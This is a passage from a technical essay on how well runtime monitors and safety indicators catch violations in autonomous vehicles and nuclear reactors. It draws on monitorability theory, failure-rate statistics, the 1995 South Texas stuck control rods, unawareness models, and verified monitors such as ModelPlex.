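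Like the pressure gauge, the monitor for "never X" catches every violation, however many situations lead to X. So finite records alone don't mean that indicators must miss violations.

This result holds only if X appears in the record whenever it happens. Passing a school bus with active signals is a suitable X, but the software may record it as passing a lorry. The monitor would then be violation-complete for the recorded events but still miss violations on the road. Kannan, Kim and colleagues observe in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that most runtime verification methods define a claim over the recorded trace, and so don't address whether it is the right trace to check. Most of the work of justifying such an indicator will probably be showing that it is.

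A monitor may also have too little memory. Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç (2018), in *A Theory of Register Monitors*, consider a server that must never issue a grant without an earlier request to match it. The number of pending requests has no upper limit, so a monitor with a fixed number of internal states cannot always keep track of them. For every $k$, there is a claim that a monitor can check with $k+1$ counters but not with $k$. The proof resembles the argument about alarm patterns, because the monitor must distinguish more histories than there are configurations that $k$ counters can reach. But if the monitor instead uses registers whose values it can also add together, six are enough for every safety property that a computer can check, though some alarms may come late.

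Some safety properties are impossible for any computer to check. According to Aceto and colleagues, Viswanathan and Kim argued that a safety property is monitorable only if it is recursively enumerable, which here means that a program can eventually confirm each violation. One example of a property that fails this test is *the computer never loads a program that would run forever*. The violation is complete as soon as such a program loads, and the record can contain the program's full text. But Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. Any monitor without false alarms must therefore miss some of these violations, even though it has all the relevant data. This limit is unlikely to matter for school buses, where the safety claim is easy to check once the record contains the right events.

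### "The vehicle eventually does Y"

Suppose the claim is that *the vehicle eventually pulls over after a sensor failure*. The monitor can accept the claim as soon as the vehicle pulls over. Until then it cannot reject the claim, because the vehicle might still pull over. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, draw such a monitor with two states, undecided before the event and satisfied after it. A vehicle that drives on forever violates the claim without ever causing an alarm, even if the monitor has more sensors.

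Engineers can avoid the problem by adding a deadline. The claim that *the vehicle pulls over within 30 seconds of a sensor failure* is a safety property, as long as the record shows time passing. It is stricter than the original, because a vehicle that takes 31 seconds violates only the new claim. The stricter claim is also more useful for most safety purposes, since the original lets the vehicle take any amount of time to pull over.

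A monitor needs a reliable clock to check deadlines. Kannan and colleagues describe a monitor that works out the time from the timestamps of incoming events. If events stop arriving when the system misses its deadline, that monitor never detects the violation. A single electrical fault could cause this by both preventing the vehicle from pulling over and cutting its data link. A monitor with its own clock can detect that events have stopped, but engineers must then make assumptions about synchronisation and transmission delays.

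Many claims combine "never" with "eventually". Aceto and colleagues arrange the possible guarantees in a hierarchy, here with their examples in words:

| What a sound monitor can do | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Reach the right verdict on every trace | Only claims true of all traces or of none |
| Catch every violation, or confirm every satisfaction | "Failure never occurs"; "success eventually comes" |
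| Reach some verdicts, with a verdict always still possible | "Failure never occurs, and success eventually comes" |
| Reach some verdicts, but sometimes lose any chance of one | "Success comes before any failure, or recovery happens infinitely often" |
| Reach no verdict at all | "Recovery happens only finitely many times" |

The last claim defeats every monitor because any finite record can continue with endless recoveries or with none.

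Researchers used to discard claims for which a monitor might reach a point where no verdict was possible, but recent work checks as much of them as possible. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, show that every claim has a best safety approximation, which is the strictest safety property that follows from it. For "failure never occurs, and success eventually comes", the approximation is "failure never occurs". A monitor for the approximation raises exactly the alarms that a sound monitor could raise for the original claim. They call it an over-approximation because it allows more traces than the claim does. Its monitor therefore misses some violations, which in this example are the runs with neither a failure nor a success.

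Their monitor also reports when no future event could lead to a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso had proposed such a report mainly to save computing power, using the example of a rover inspecting a nuclear facility. The report would also be useful to a safety operator, because from then on the monitor provides no coverage of the claim it was checking.

### "Fewer than one failure in 100 million hours"

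Like the incident budget described earlier, this claim is about a rate over many runs, so a single early failure does not refute it, and 100 million hours without a failure do not prove it. By contrast, *no failure occurs in the fleet's first 100 million hours* is a "never" claim with a time limit, and one failure would refute it. Ciccone and colleagues allow for claims about whole sets of runs, which a monitor observes through a finite collection of finite records. A failure rate also requires a probability model.

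In the simplest model, failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. The expected number in 100 million hours is one at the limit and two at double the limit. Suppose the record includes every failure and the operator wants an alarm when the rate is double the limit.

| Alarm after | False alarm, rate at the limit | Miss, rate double the limit |
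|---|---|---|
| 2 or more failures | 26% | 41% |
| 4 or more failures | 2% | 86% |

The two distributions overlap by 67%, so by the earlier inequality, the two error rates of any rule based on this count must sum to at least 67%. A doubled rate is hard to detect even though the operator knows exactly what kind of failure to count and has counted every one. With a billion hours of operation, the overlap drops to about 19%.

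A monitor could output an estimate instead of an alarm. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) compares a server's longest response time with its average response time. The longest time observed so far can only rise, so it is always a valid lower bound on the final value. The running average can rise or fall, so no value it reaches is final. An estimated failure rate behaves like the average. A monitor could also output an interval of real numbers, as the monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) do.

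Narrowing the range takes a very long time when the rate is this low. Under the same Poisson model, an operator needs about 300 million hours without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about 82 years to accumulate those hours. Developers would change the software many times in those years, so the operator could no longer safely assume a constant rate.

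## Violations of kinds nobody listed

Counting failures per 100 million hours requires knowing what to count, but in an open world some violations are of kinds that nobody has described. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that industry safety standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards, and that driving without a human in an open world greatly widens what safety has to cover. Some engineers also argue that nobody can assign a probability to a failure of an undiscovered kind.

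### Three control rods at South Texas

*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) makes that argument about nuclear reactors and illustrates it with an event at the South Texas Project, a power plant. Control rods absorb neutrons, so dropping them into a reactor's core stops the chain reaction. On 18 December 1995, an electrical fault shut down Unit 1 from full power, and three of its 57 control rods stopped six steps, or about 9.5 cm, short of the bottom (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Bulletin 96-01*, 1996). One drifted down within an hour, and the operators later inserted the other two manually.

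After each refuelling, plant staff time the rods' fall from release to the section where they start braking. The rods had passed this test. When staff repeated it after the shutdown, the same three rods and a fourth stopped short, but their fall times had not changed significantly. The test missed the violation because the timing ended before the point where the rods stuck. They stuck because the guide tubes they slide into had distorted, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Generic Communication; Control Rod Insertion Problems* (1997) explains. After long use, the fuel assemblies were not stiff enough to resist buckling.

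Recoil did look different. A rod normally recoils when its spring meets the fuel assembly, but the affected rods showed none. The Commission then asked plants of the same make to record recoil as well as fall times. Four of the five rods that stuck in Unit 2 in February 1997 had recoiled at most once in tests the year before, so missing recoil may give early warning. It can also give false alarms, because one rod in Unit 2 showed no recoil but went all the way in.

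The plant also had an indicator that worked that night. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspection Report 50-498/96-12* (1996) describes a display that showed all three rods six steps out. The operators decided that the display was inaccurate, although it had no history of such errors, and skipped the emergency injection of boron that their procedure required. The shift supervisor told the Commission that every rod had gone in. An evaluation the next day found that the display had been right. The inspectors judged that the actual effect on safety was negligible, but they did not consider the operators' behaviour negligible.

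Like the pressure gauge, the display measured the condition in the claim, so it responded to a cause nobody had listed, although its alarm didn't help until someone believed it.

### Wortman and Kee's argument

Wortman and Kee set out their argument in the language of probability theory:

1. Let $\Omega$ be the set of everything that could happen to a protective system during its life. $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of all events that matter for predicting its behaviour, and $P$ gives their probabilities.
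2. Let $\mathcal{F}_t$ be the events that engineers know about by time $t$. This collection can grow but never shrinks. It starts with $\mathcal{F}_0$, which includes the failure modes that the designers identified.
3. The set difference $A_t = \mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{F}_t$ contains what engineers have yet to discover.
4. Let $X_t$ be 1 if the protections work at time $t$ and 0 if they don't. Engineers can calculate $P(X_t = 0)$ only if $P(A_t) = 0$. Otherwise they have to settle for $P(X_t = 0 \mid \mathcal{F}_t)$, the probability given what they know.
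5. Let $T$ be the time at which some event first reveals an undiscovered failure mode. $T$ is called a stopping time if, at every time $t$, the information in $\mathcal{F}_t$ determines whether $T$ has already come. Since $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains nothing about the undiscovered mode, $T$ is not a stopping time.
6. Therefore $P(X_T = 0 \mid \mathcal{F}_t)$, the probability that the protections fail at that moment, is not well defined. In their words, "it is impossible to quantify the probability of events that depend on T".

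They conclude that regulators should not rely completely on calculated probabilities. Safety margins and several layers of protection can help against failures nobody has thought of. At South Texas, the design margin kept the reactor shut down with three rods slightly out.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

The notation in step 4 is faulty because $A_t$ is a collection of events rather than an event, so $P$ does not give it a probability. This might be repairable. Step 6 has a more serious fault, because an event does not have to belong to $\mathcal{F}_t$ to have a probability given $\mathcal{F}_t$. For example, today's information does not include the result of tomorrow's coin toss, but the probability of heads given today's information is one half. The standard theory only requires the event to belong to $\mathcal{F}$, and Wortman and Kee themselves state that $T$ is measurable in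 the full probability space.

If $T$ is not a stopping time, engineers cannot always tell whether $T$ has come. For example, a hidden crack may start to form in a pipe without anyone noticing. Engineers can still estimate the probability that such a crack will start within ten years.

Wortman and Kee also concede that risk assessments work with functional failures, which are collections of failure modes "including any unexpected ones". A control rod stopping short is one such failure. Federal design criteria already required a margin for stuck rods, and engineers could have counted rods that stopped short without knowing about distorted tubes.

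The same approach works for a whole safety case. Fix the list of known kinds of violation on a certain date, and let $R$ be the event that a violation occurs whose kind is not on the list. If $L$ is the event that a violation of a listed kind occurs, and each violation is of one kind, then

$$P(R) = P(V) - P(L).$$

This makes sense without anyone having to describe the contents of $R$. When a violation comes to light, a reviewer can check it against the old list to see whether it belongs to $R$. Past violations found to be in $R$ therefore provide some evidence about $P(R)$, although a count of them will miss any that nobody noticed.

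Wortman and Kee are partly right. An estimate that adds up only the listed failure modes leaves out $P(R)$, so it is too low unless the analyst has overestimated something else. They are also right that nobody can be fully confident, on any particular date, that the list is complete.

### What an alarm is worth against an unlisted kind

Abner Shimony, a philosopher of science, used the term "catch-all hypothesis" in *Scientific Inference* (1970) for the hypothesis that none of the specific hypotheses under consideration is true. A scientist can give the catch-all a probability, but it is harder to say how probable a particular observation would be if the catch-all were true, because the catch-all describes no mechanism that would produce the observation.

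Operators face the same difficulty when they ask how probable an alarm is during a violation of an unlisted kind. Let $u$ be the share of violations that are of unlisted kinds, $c_L$ the coverage of listed kinds and $c_R$ the coverage of unlisted ones. Overall coverage is

$$c = (1-u)\,c_L + u\,c_R.$$

Suppose tests show that $c_L$ is 95%. If unlisted kinds make up 10% of violations, overall coverage could be from 85.5% to 95.5%, depending on $c_R$. If they make up 40%, the range would be 57% to 97%. More tests on the listed kinds would not narrow either range. $c_R$ can also differ greatly between two indicators for the same claim. At South Texas, the fall-time test detected none of the three stuck rods, while the position display detected all of them.

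This is a better version of Wortman and Kee's worry. $c_R$ has a value, but an operator may have little basis for estimating it.

### Unawareness

Not knowing whether something is true is different from never having thought of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man having a house built who fails to foresee that city regulations might forbid his driveway. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and he does not know that he doesn't know.

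Economists usually model knowledge with a set of possible states, $\Omega$. Let $K(E)$ be the states in which the man knows that event $E$ has happened, and $U(E)$ those in which he is unaware of the possibility of $E$. The symbol $\neg$ means "all other states". Dekel and colleagues require three things of unawareness:

- If he is unaware of $E$, he does not know $E$, and does not know that he doesn't know it: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K\neg K(E)$.
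- He never knows that he is unaware of a specific event: $KU(E) = \emptyset$.
- If he is unaware of $E$, he is also unaware of being unaware of it: $U(E) \subseteq UU(E)$.

Models of knowledge usually assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so $K(\Omega) = \Omega$. With this assumption,

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset.$$

The man is therefore never unaware of anything. A model that includes the driveway regulations among its states, and assumes that the man understands all the states, cannot represent a case in which he overlooked the regulations.

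Other researchers have disputed how much the proof shows. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may well be able to represent two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects the assumption that $K(\Omega) = \Omega$ for someone who is unaware of something. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, accept the result and build a more general model that allows unawareness.

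Whoever is right, the proof does not rule out a catch-all. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible for a person to know he is unaware of something, as long as he does not know which event it is. An engineer can likewise expect unlisted kinds of violation without being able to name one, but cannot design an indicator specifically for a kind that nobody can name.

When someone discovers a new kind of violation, engineers also have to revise the probabilities of the old ones. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose engineers had attributed 60% of stuck rods to debris, 30% to faulty drive mechanisms and 10% to anything else. After South Texas, they attribute 40% to distorted tubes and keep 10% for anything else. They split the remaining 50% two to one, as before, which gives about 33%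 to debris and 17% to drive mechanisms.

The rule does not determine the 40% for distorted tubes or the 10% for further surprises. It also seems wrong when the discovery casts doubt on an old diagnosis. If engineers find that distorted tubes caused many of the cases they had blamed on debris, they should lower the share for debris more than the share for drive mechanisms.

### Many rare kinds of problem

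The size of $u$ depends on how the risk is spread over different kinds of violation. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cases in which an automated vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, developers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

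The table shows a smaller comparison, in which 10% of trips have a problem in both towns and no trip has more than one.

| | Town with 10 kinds, each on 1% of trips | Town with 10,000 kinds, each on 0.001% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a problem at first | 10% | 10% |
| After removing the ten commonest kinds | 0% | 9.99% |
| Kinds seen in 1,000 trips | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
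| After removing every kind seen in 1,000 trips | almost certainly 0% | about 9.9% |
| Trips needed to halve the risk, removing each kind once seen | about 69 | about 69,300 |

In the town with 10,000 kinds, all of them are equally common, so any ten can count as the ten most common. Developers in both towns see about 100 problems in their first 1,000 trips, and only the number of repeats differs. If each indicator catches one kind, ten indicators give 0.1% coverage in the town with 10,000 kinds and 100% in the other.

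According to the heavy-tail argument, each rare kind of violation adds almost nothing to the risk, but there are so many kinds that together they can account for most of it. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that, in that case, repeatedly driving a vehicle until it fails and then fixing the failure might never make it acceptably safe.

We should expect many rare kinds of violation on the road. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* traces them to the many ways situations can differ. Just 20 features that are each present or absent, such as rain, roadworks or a child near the kerb, give over a million combinations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives an example in which every part is ordinary. A person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they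 want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. An indicator that only checked whether the vehicle stopped at each sign would miss a vehicle that stopped but drove on too early.

The heaviness of the tail is much less certain. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his 2018 slides. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a heavy-tailed formula fits data from several countries, including rare, dangerous events, but those data describe how drivers and automated vehicles behave, not how many different kinds of problem they meet. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* also includes the objection that real tails end somewhere, since an insurer cannot lose more than the value of everything it insures. A limit helps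 little here, because the tail in the table ends after 10,000 kinds and is still too long for the developers to deal with.

A better objection is that the argument counts each kind separately, although one fix may deal with many. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. A list of situations might have separate entries for raincoats, work vests and school uniforms in each type of street and weather, but these failures share a cause and perhaps a remedy. The position display would also have caught rods stuck by debris. The 0.1% coverage in the table therefore applies to ten narrow indicators, and ten broader ones could cover far more.

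Fixes can also be less effective than assumed in the table. Koopman cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, even though their failure to stop was a well-known kind of violation by then.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Indicators can also start missing violations of a kind that engineers listed and tested. For example, the earlier stopping-distance indicator compares the distance to the obstacle with $u^2/10$, which is the stopping distance in metres when the brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s². If wear reduces this rate to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs $u^2/8$ metres, so at 20 m/s it needs 50 m instead of 40. At that speed, the indicator misses every violation in which the obstacle is between 40 and 50 m away.

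The engineers knew about obstacles, speed and worn brakes, so this case does not belong in the catch-all. Their mistake was to keep the same threshold after the relationship between the measurement and the claim had changed. If the brakes had improved, that threshold would have produced false alarms.

The distinction matters because engineers can test brakes on a schedule and adjust the threshold before anything goes wrong, but they cannot schedule a test for a kind of violation that nobody has imagined. Sometimes the two problems occur together. At South Texas, the expected gradual ageing of the fuel led to buckling, which nobody there had anticipated.

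Vehicles may change faster than reactor fuel. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience. These changes also make the long tail harder to shorten. Developers in the town with 10,000 kinds need about 69,300 trips to remove half of them, and new roads, vehicles and software may have added others in that time.

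### Restricting where the system operates

Developers can respond by operating only in conditions they understand. A robotaxi that never drives in snow cannot have an accident caused by snow. Holding ten of the 20 features in the earlier example constant, say by avoiding motorways, night driving and heavy rain, also cuts the number of combinations from more than a million to just over 1,000. Vehicles then meet each remaining combination more often, so testing reveals its problems sooner.

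Koopman's account partly supports this. He thinks robotaxis still need remote assistants, people who help when the software is unsure, unless the robotaxis operate within very tight limits. He also links recent problems to expansion, because more vehicles in more cities meet more edge cases.

However, a map boundary does not exclude the features that vary most. Koopman's examples from his own experience include foot races, Halloween, detours for prolonged bridge repairs, chairs left out to reserve parking spaces, and students running across a busy road just before class, all of which can occur within a few streets. These examples are evidence that a small area is not a closed world. They do not show that it is no safer, because Koopman does not measure how much risk remains after a restriction.

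The reactor record shows another difficulty, which is deciding where to put the boundary. Rods stuck in fuel with high burnup, meaning fuel that had already produced a lot of energy per tonne. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the affected fuel designs acceptable up to certain burnup levels, because nobody had seen rods stick below them. But at South Texas Unit 1, the lowest burnup at which a rod had stuck kept falling:

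| Date | Lowest burnup of fuel with a stuck rod (megawatt-days per tonne of uranium) |
|---|---|
| December 1995 | above 42,880 |
| May 1996 | 32,200 |
| January 1997 | 26,100 |

A limit based on the first event would have been too high for what came next. The last figure comes from a different type of fuel, though, so the change does not show a single limit getting lower. In 1997 the Commission proposed testing rods in cores of this length once burnup passed 25,000, and again about every 2,500 after that. It also warned that unknown factors might be contributing.

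Plant operators can calculate fuel burnup and know when it has crossed the limit, but a robotaxi restricted to dry roads depends on its sensors to detect a wet one. If they miss it, the car will keep driving outside its limits without an alarm.

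## Alarms for anything not known to be safe

To limit where a system may run, an operator has to know which conditions to exclude. Engineers can instead describe the operation they know to be safe and have a monitor raise an alarm whenever the system operates outside that description. Kinds of violation that nobody listed then don't need their own indicators.

Let $K$ be the situations that engineers know to be safe, and let the alarm set $A$ be everything outside $K$. If $K$ contains no violation, then

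$$K \cap V = \emptyset \quad\Rightarrow\quad V \subseteq A.$$

The alarms cover every violation, but they also go off in every safe situation that engineers left out of $K$. The constant alarm is the extreme case, in which $K$ is empty. The design works only if $K$ contains no violations and the monitor can tell from its observations whether the system is still in $K$. Engineers can try to get such a $K$ by proving that a model is safe or by learning from data what normal operation looks like.

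### A braking rule with a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a mathematical model of both the decisions a controller may make and how the physical world responds. The paper's example is a water tank, but the method also suits a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle.

Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle in metres and $u$ the speed in m/s. At least every half second, the driving software chooses either to hold its speed or to brake at 5 m/s². As in the earlier example, stopping takes $u^2/10$ metres. The model allows the vehicle to hold its speed only if

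$$d \ge \frac{u^2}{10} + \frac{u}{2},$$

where $u/2$ is the distance it can cover before the next decision. The claim is that *the vehicle never hits the obstacle*, so $d$ must not fall below zero.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true however long the model runs. The invariant here is $d \ge u^2/10$, which means there is still room to stop.

1. The invariant is true at the start, by assumption.
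2. Suppose the vehicle holds its speed for up to half a second. It covers at most $u/2$ metres, and the rule allowed this only if it had $u/2$ metres to spare. The invariant is still true.
3. Suppose the vehicle brakes for $t$ seconds. Its speed falls to $u-5t$ and its distance to $d - ut + 2.5t^2$. The new stopping distance is $(u-5t)^2/10 = u^2/10 - ut + 2.5t^2$. Both sides of the invariant have changed by the same amount, so it is still true.
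4. Since $u^2/10$ is never negative, the invariant implies that $d \ge 0$.

The proof covers every speed, distance and sequence of decisions that the model allows, without anyone having to list them. But it is a proof about equations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that such a proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

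### Checking that the vehicle fits the model

ModelPlex therefore adds a check during operation. From the model, a theorem prover derives an arithmetic formula that compares two consecutive sets of readings. If the formula is true, the model could have produced the second set from the first. There are three such monitors:

- The controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the brakes or engine. If the model does not allow the command, a fallback action with its own proof replaces it.
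- The model monitor tests whether the latest readings fit the previous ones.
- The prediction monitor tests whether a deviation of limited size could break the invariant before the next decision.

The formulas take little compute to evaluate. Mitsch and Platzer obtained controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system. The monitors had 12 to 163 operators, and the faster of their two automatic procedures derived each one in at most 24 seconds.

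Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 58 m from the obstacle. The rule requires 50 m, so the vehicle may hold its speed. Half a second later it is at 48 m, and the software again issues a command to hold speed. The controller monitor rejects the command and brakes. Stopping takes 40 m, so the vehicle stops 8 m from the obstacle. The software that issued the unsafe command could be an unverified neural network.

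Now suppose that wear has reduced the braking to 4 m/s² and nobody knows.

| Seconds of braking | Speed (m/s) | Speed in the model (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Room to stop according to the model, $u^2/10$ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 48 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 32.4 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The model monitor raises an alarm after half a second, because the speed is 18 m/s instead of 17.5. A monitor that tested only the invariant would react at 3 seconds, and one that tested the claim would react only at the crash. Mitsch and Platzer reject both alternatives because they react too late.

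In this example, even the model monitor raises its alarm too late. The vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, but with worn brakes it needs 40.5 m to stop from 18 m/s, and it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The prediction monitor would not have prevented the collision either, because its guarantee covers one control cycle and the fault lasts for the whole stop. Engineers would have to model the worst brakes they expect and prove the model safe again. With braking of at least 4 m/s², the vehicle may hold its speed at 20 m/s only if the obstacle is at least 60 m away. At 58 m, it would have braked immediately and stopped 8 m short of the obstacle. But vehicles with good brakes would also have to brake 10 m earlier.

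In Mitsch and Platzer's simulated water tank, the controller ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an inflow that would have overfilled the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow raised the water by a tenth of the maximum level. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command itself was allowed. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the disturbance happened to be small enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

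### Where the guarantee stops

Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that the safety claim is true at the latest reading if three conditions hold. The model must be proven safe from every state that meets some starting condition, the real system must start in such a state, and every consecutive pair of readings must pass the model monitor. Quantities outside the model may change freely as long as they are irrelevant to the claim and the monitor.

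Whatever its cause, a violation that appears in correct readings always comes with a failed check, either at that reading or before it, so coverage of these violations is 100%. The theorem does not cover what happens between readings. To cover that, Mitsch and Platzer need a limit on how far the real physics can differ from the model. Without one, the fallback is only a best effort.

Engineers can include sensor error in the model if they know its size. If the distance reading may be wrong by up to 2 m, they add 2 m to the distance required for holding speed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to such cases. An error that nobody included is more dangerous. Suppose the brakes are good but the sensor always adds 10 m. At a reading of 58 m, the controller monitor lets the vehicle hold its speed for another half second, although the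 true distance is 48 m. The vehicle starts to brake at a true distance of 38 m and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The readings up to the impact fit the model because a constant error does not affect the change from one reading to the next.

Similarly, the monitor can detect a change in a quantity it does not measure only if that change affects one it does measure. If the obstacle is a parked car that starts rolling towards the vehicle, the distance shrinks faster than the model allows and the monitor raises an alarm. But a child running in from the side may not affect the measured distance, in which case the monitor may not raise an alarm.

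The specification can also be wrong. If it only requires a safe distance from obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, the vehicle can meet it while overtaking a stopped school bus. The claim that the vehicle is safe around school buses would then be false, even though the proof is correct and the readings fit the model. To catch this violation, engineers would have to prove safety for a model that includes the bus's signals, and the vehicle would have to detect those signals.

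Finally, there may be no safe fallback. A slow robot in a corridor can usually stop safely, but an aircraft close to landing cannot. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns a proven model into machine code for a ground robot. The robot may drive only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least $\varepsilon V$, where $V$ is its top speed and $\varepsilon$ is the longest time between decisions. If the driving software breaks this rule, the code sets the speed to zero, which is proven safe in the model. If the physical world departs from the model, the code exits the control loop with an error message, and any recovery after that is unverified. The proof also assumes that the sensors are correct.

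Bohrer and colleagues avoid some false alarms by not requiring the robot to follow the model's exact path. After $t$ seconds at speed $v$, the distance must be at least $v(\varepsilon - t)$, which is how far the robot would travel at that speed in the rest of the cycle. The code stores each number as a range to account for rounding, so some results are undecided. When it cannot tell whether a command is allowed, it uses the fallback.

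*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) applies the same tools to simulated robots that follow a route and reports that a simple model with tolerances was good enough for realistic simulations. The guarantee holds only if the physical assumptions are true and someone supplies collision-free routes.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose estimating the probability that a proof still applies. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its neural network for reading sonar images was too complex to include in the model they verified, so they assumed that its errors stay within a limit. They list six assumptions:

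1. The vehicle is in a state that the verification covered.
2. It moves as the model predicts.
3. The error in the distance to an obstacle is limited.
4. The errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are limited.
5. The detector misses no obstacle.
6. The detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

If the assumptions together imply safety, and $H_i$ is the event that assumption $i$ is true, then

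$$P(\text{safe}) \ge P(H_1 \cap \dots \cap H_n).$$

A false assumption doesn't always cause a violation. For example, a strong current may push the vehicle off its predicted path while it is far from any obstacle. To reduce false alarms in such cases, Ruchkin and colleagues ignore assumptions that don't matter at the moment. The fifth assumption is irrelevant when the detector reports an obstacle, because the detector hasn't missed that obstacle, and the third and sixth are irrelevant when it reports nothing.

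However, the paper's formula swaps the fifth and sixth assumptions. It includes the assumption about false reports when there is no report, and the assumption about missed obstacles when there is a report. With a single obstacle, neither error can occur in those cases, so a monitor that followed the formula literally would never check for a missed obstacle. The mistake is easy to correct, but it shows that a monitor's specification can also be wrong.

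Combining the probabilities is also difficult because the assumptions tend to fail or hold together. For example, murky water can make the detector miss an obstacle and also spoil its distance estimates. If five assumptions each have a probability of 99%, the probability that all five are true is 95.1% if they are independent, and between 95% and 99% if nothing is known about how they depend on each other. At 90% each, that range becomes 50% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use.

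The inequality also requires a complete list of assumptions. An assumption that nobody noticed can be false while every monitored one is true, so it has the same effect as the missing side claim in an inductive safety argument. The position paper by Ruchkin and colleagues presents no measurements, so we don't know how many violations such a monitor would catch.

### Learning the model from recorded runs

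When engineers cannot write down the probabilities in a model, they can estimate them from recorded runs. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden Markov models, in which the system moves between states with certain probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy observations of those states. The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate the risk of a violation within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if this risk exceeds a threshold.

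Their models give each probability as an interval, and the monitor uses the highest risk that the intervals allow. The intervals start out wide and narrow as data arrive. Suppose a state has two possible successors, one of them dangerous, and the probability of moving to the dangerous one starts at 1% to 99%. Give this starting interval the weight of 10 observations. If the system visits the state $N$ times and moves to the dangerous successor $k$ times, the new limits are

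$$\frac{10 \times 0.01 + k}{10 + N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10 \times 0.99 + k}{10 + N}.$$

| Visits | Moves to the dangerous state | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% to 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5% to 54.5% |
| 90 | 9 | 9.1% to 18.9% |

The observed frequency is 10% in both of the last two rows, but the monitor assigns a much higher risk to the state with fewer visits. It therefore treats rarely visited states as dangerous until the data show otherwise. The method gives the old interval less weight when new data contradict it.

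Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its estimate of the risk is never lower than that of an ideal monitor, which uses the true probabilities and the same observations. They prove that their monitor is cautious if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. A cautious monitor can still miss violations. If the true risk after some observations is 5% and the alarm threshold is 10%, even the ideal monitor raises no alarm, and one in 20 of those runs ends in a violation. The true probability can also lie outside its interval. For example, if the true probability in the last row of the table were 20%, an unlucky sample would have produced an interval that excludes it. The intervals are certain to converge on the true probabilities only with unlimited data, and only if the engineers chose the right states.

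The tests simulated an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, one robot observing another, and a game of snakes and ladders. On most benchmarks, the researchers tested each learned monitor on 500 runs and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For comparison, they also learned models with single estimates in place of intervals. In one robot benchmark, these models understated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the interval models almost always overstated it. The difference was largest in a benchmark with regions that the system hardly ever enters, where the single-estimate models sometimes labelled high-risk runs as low-risk.

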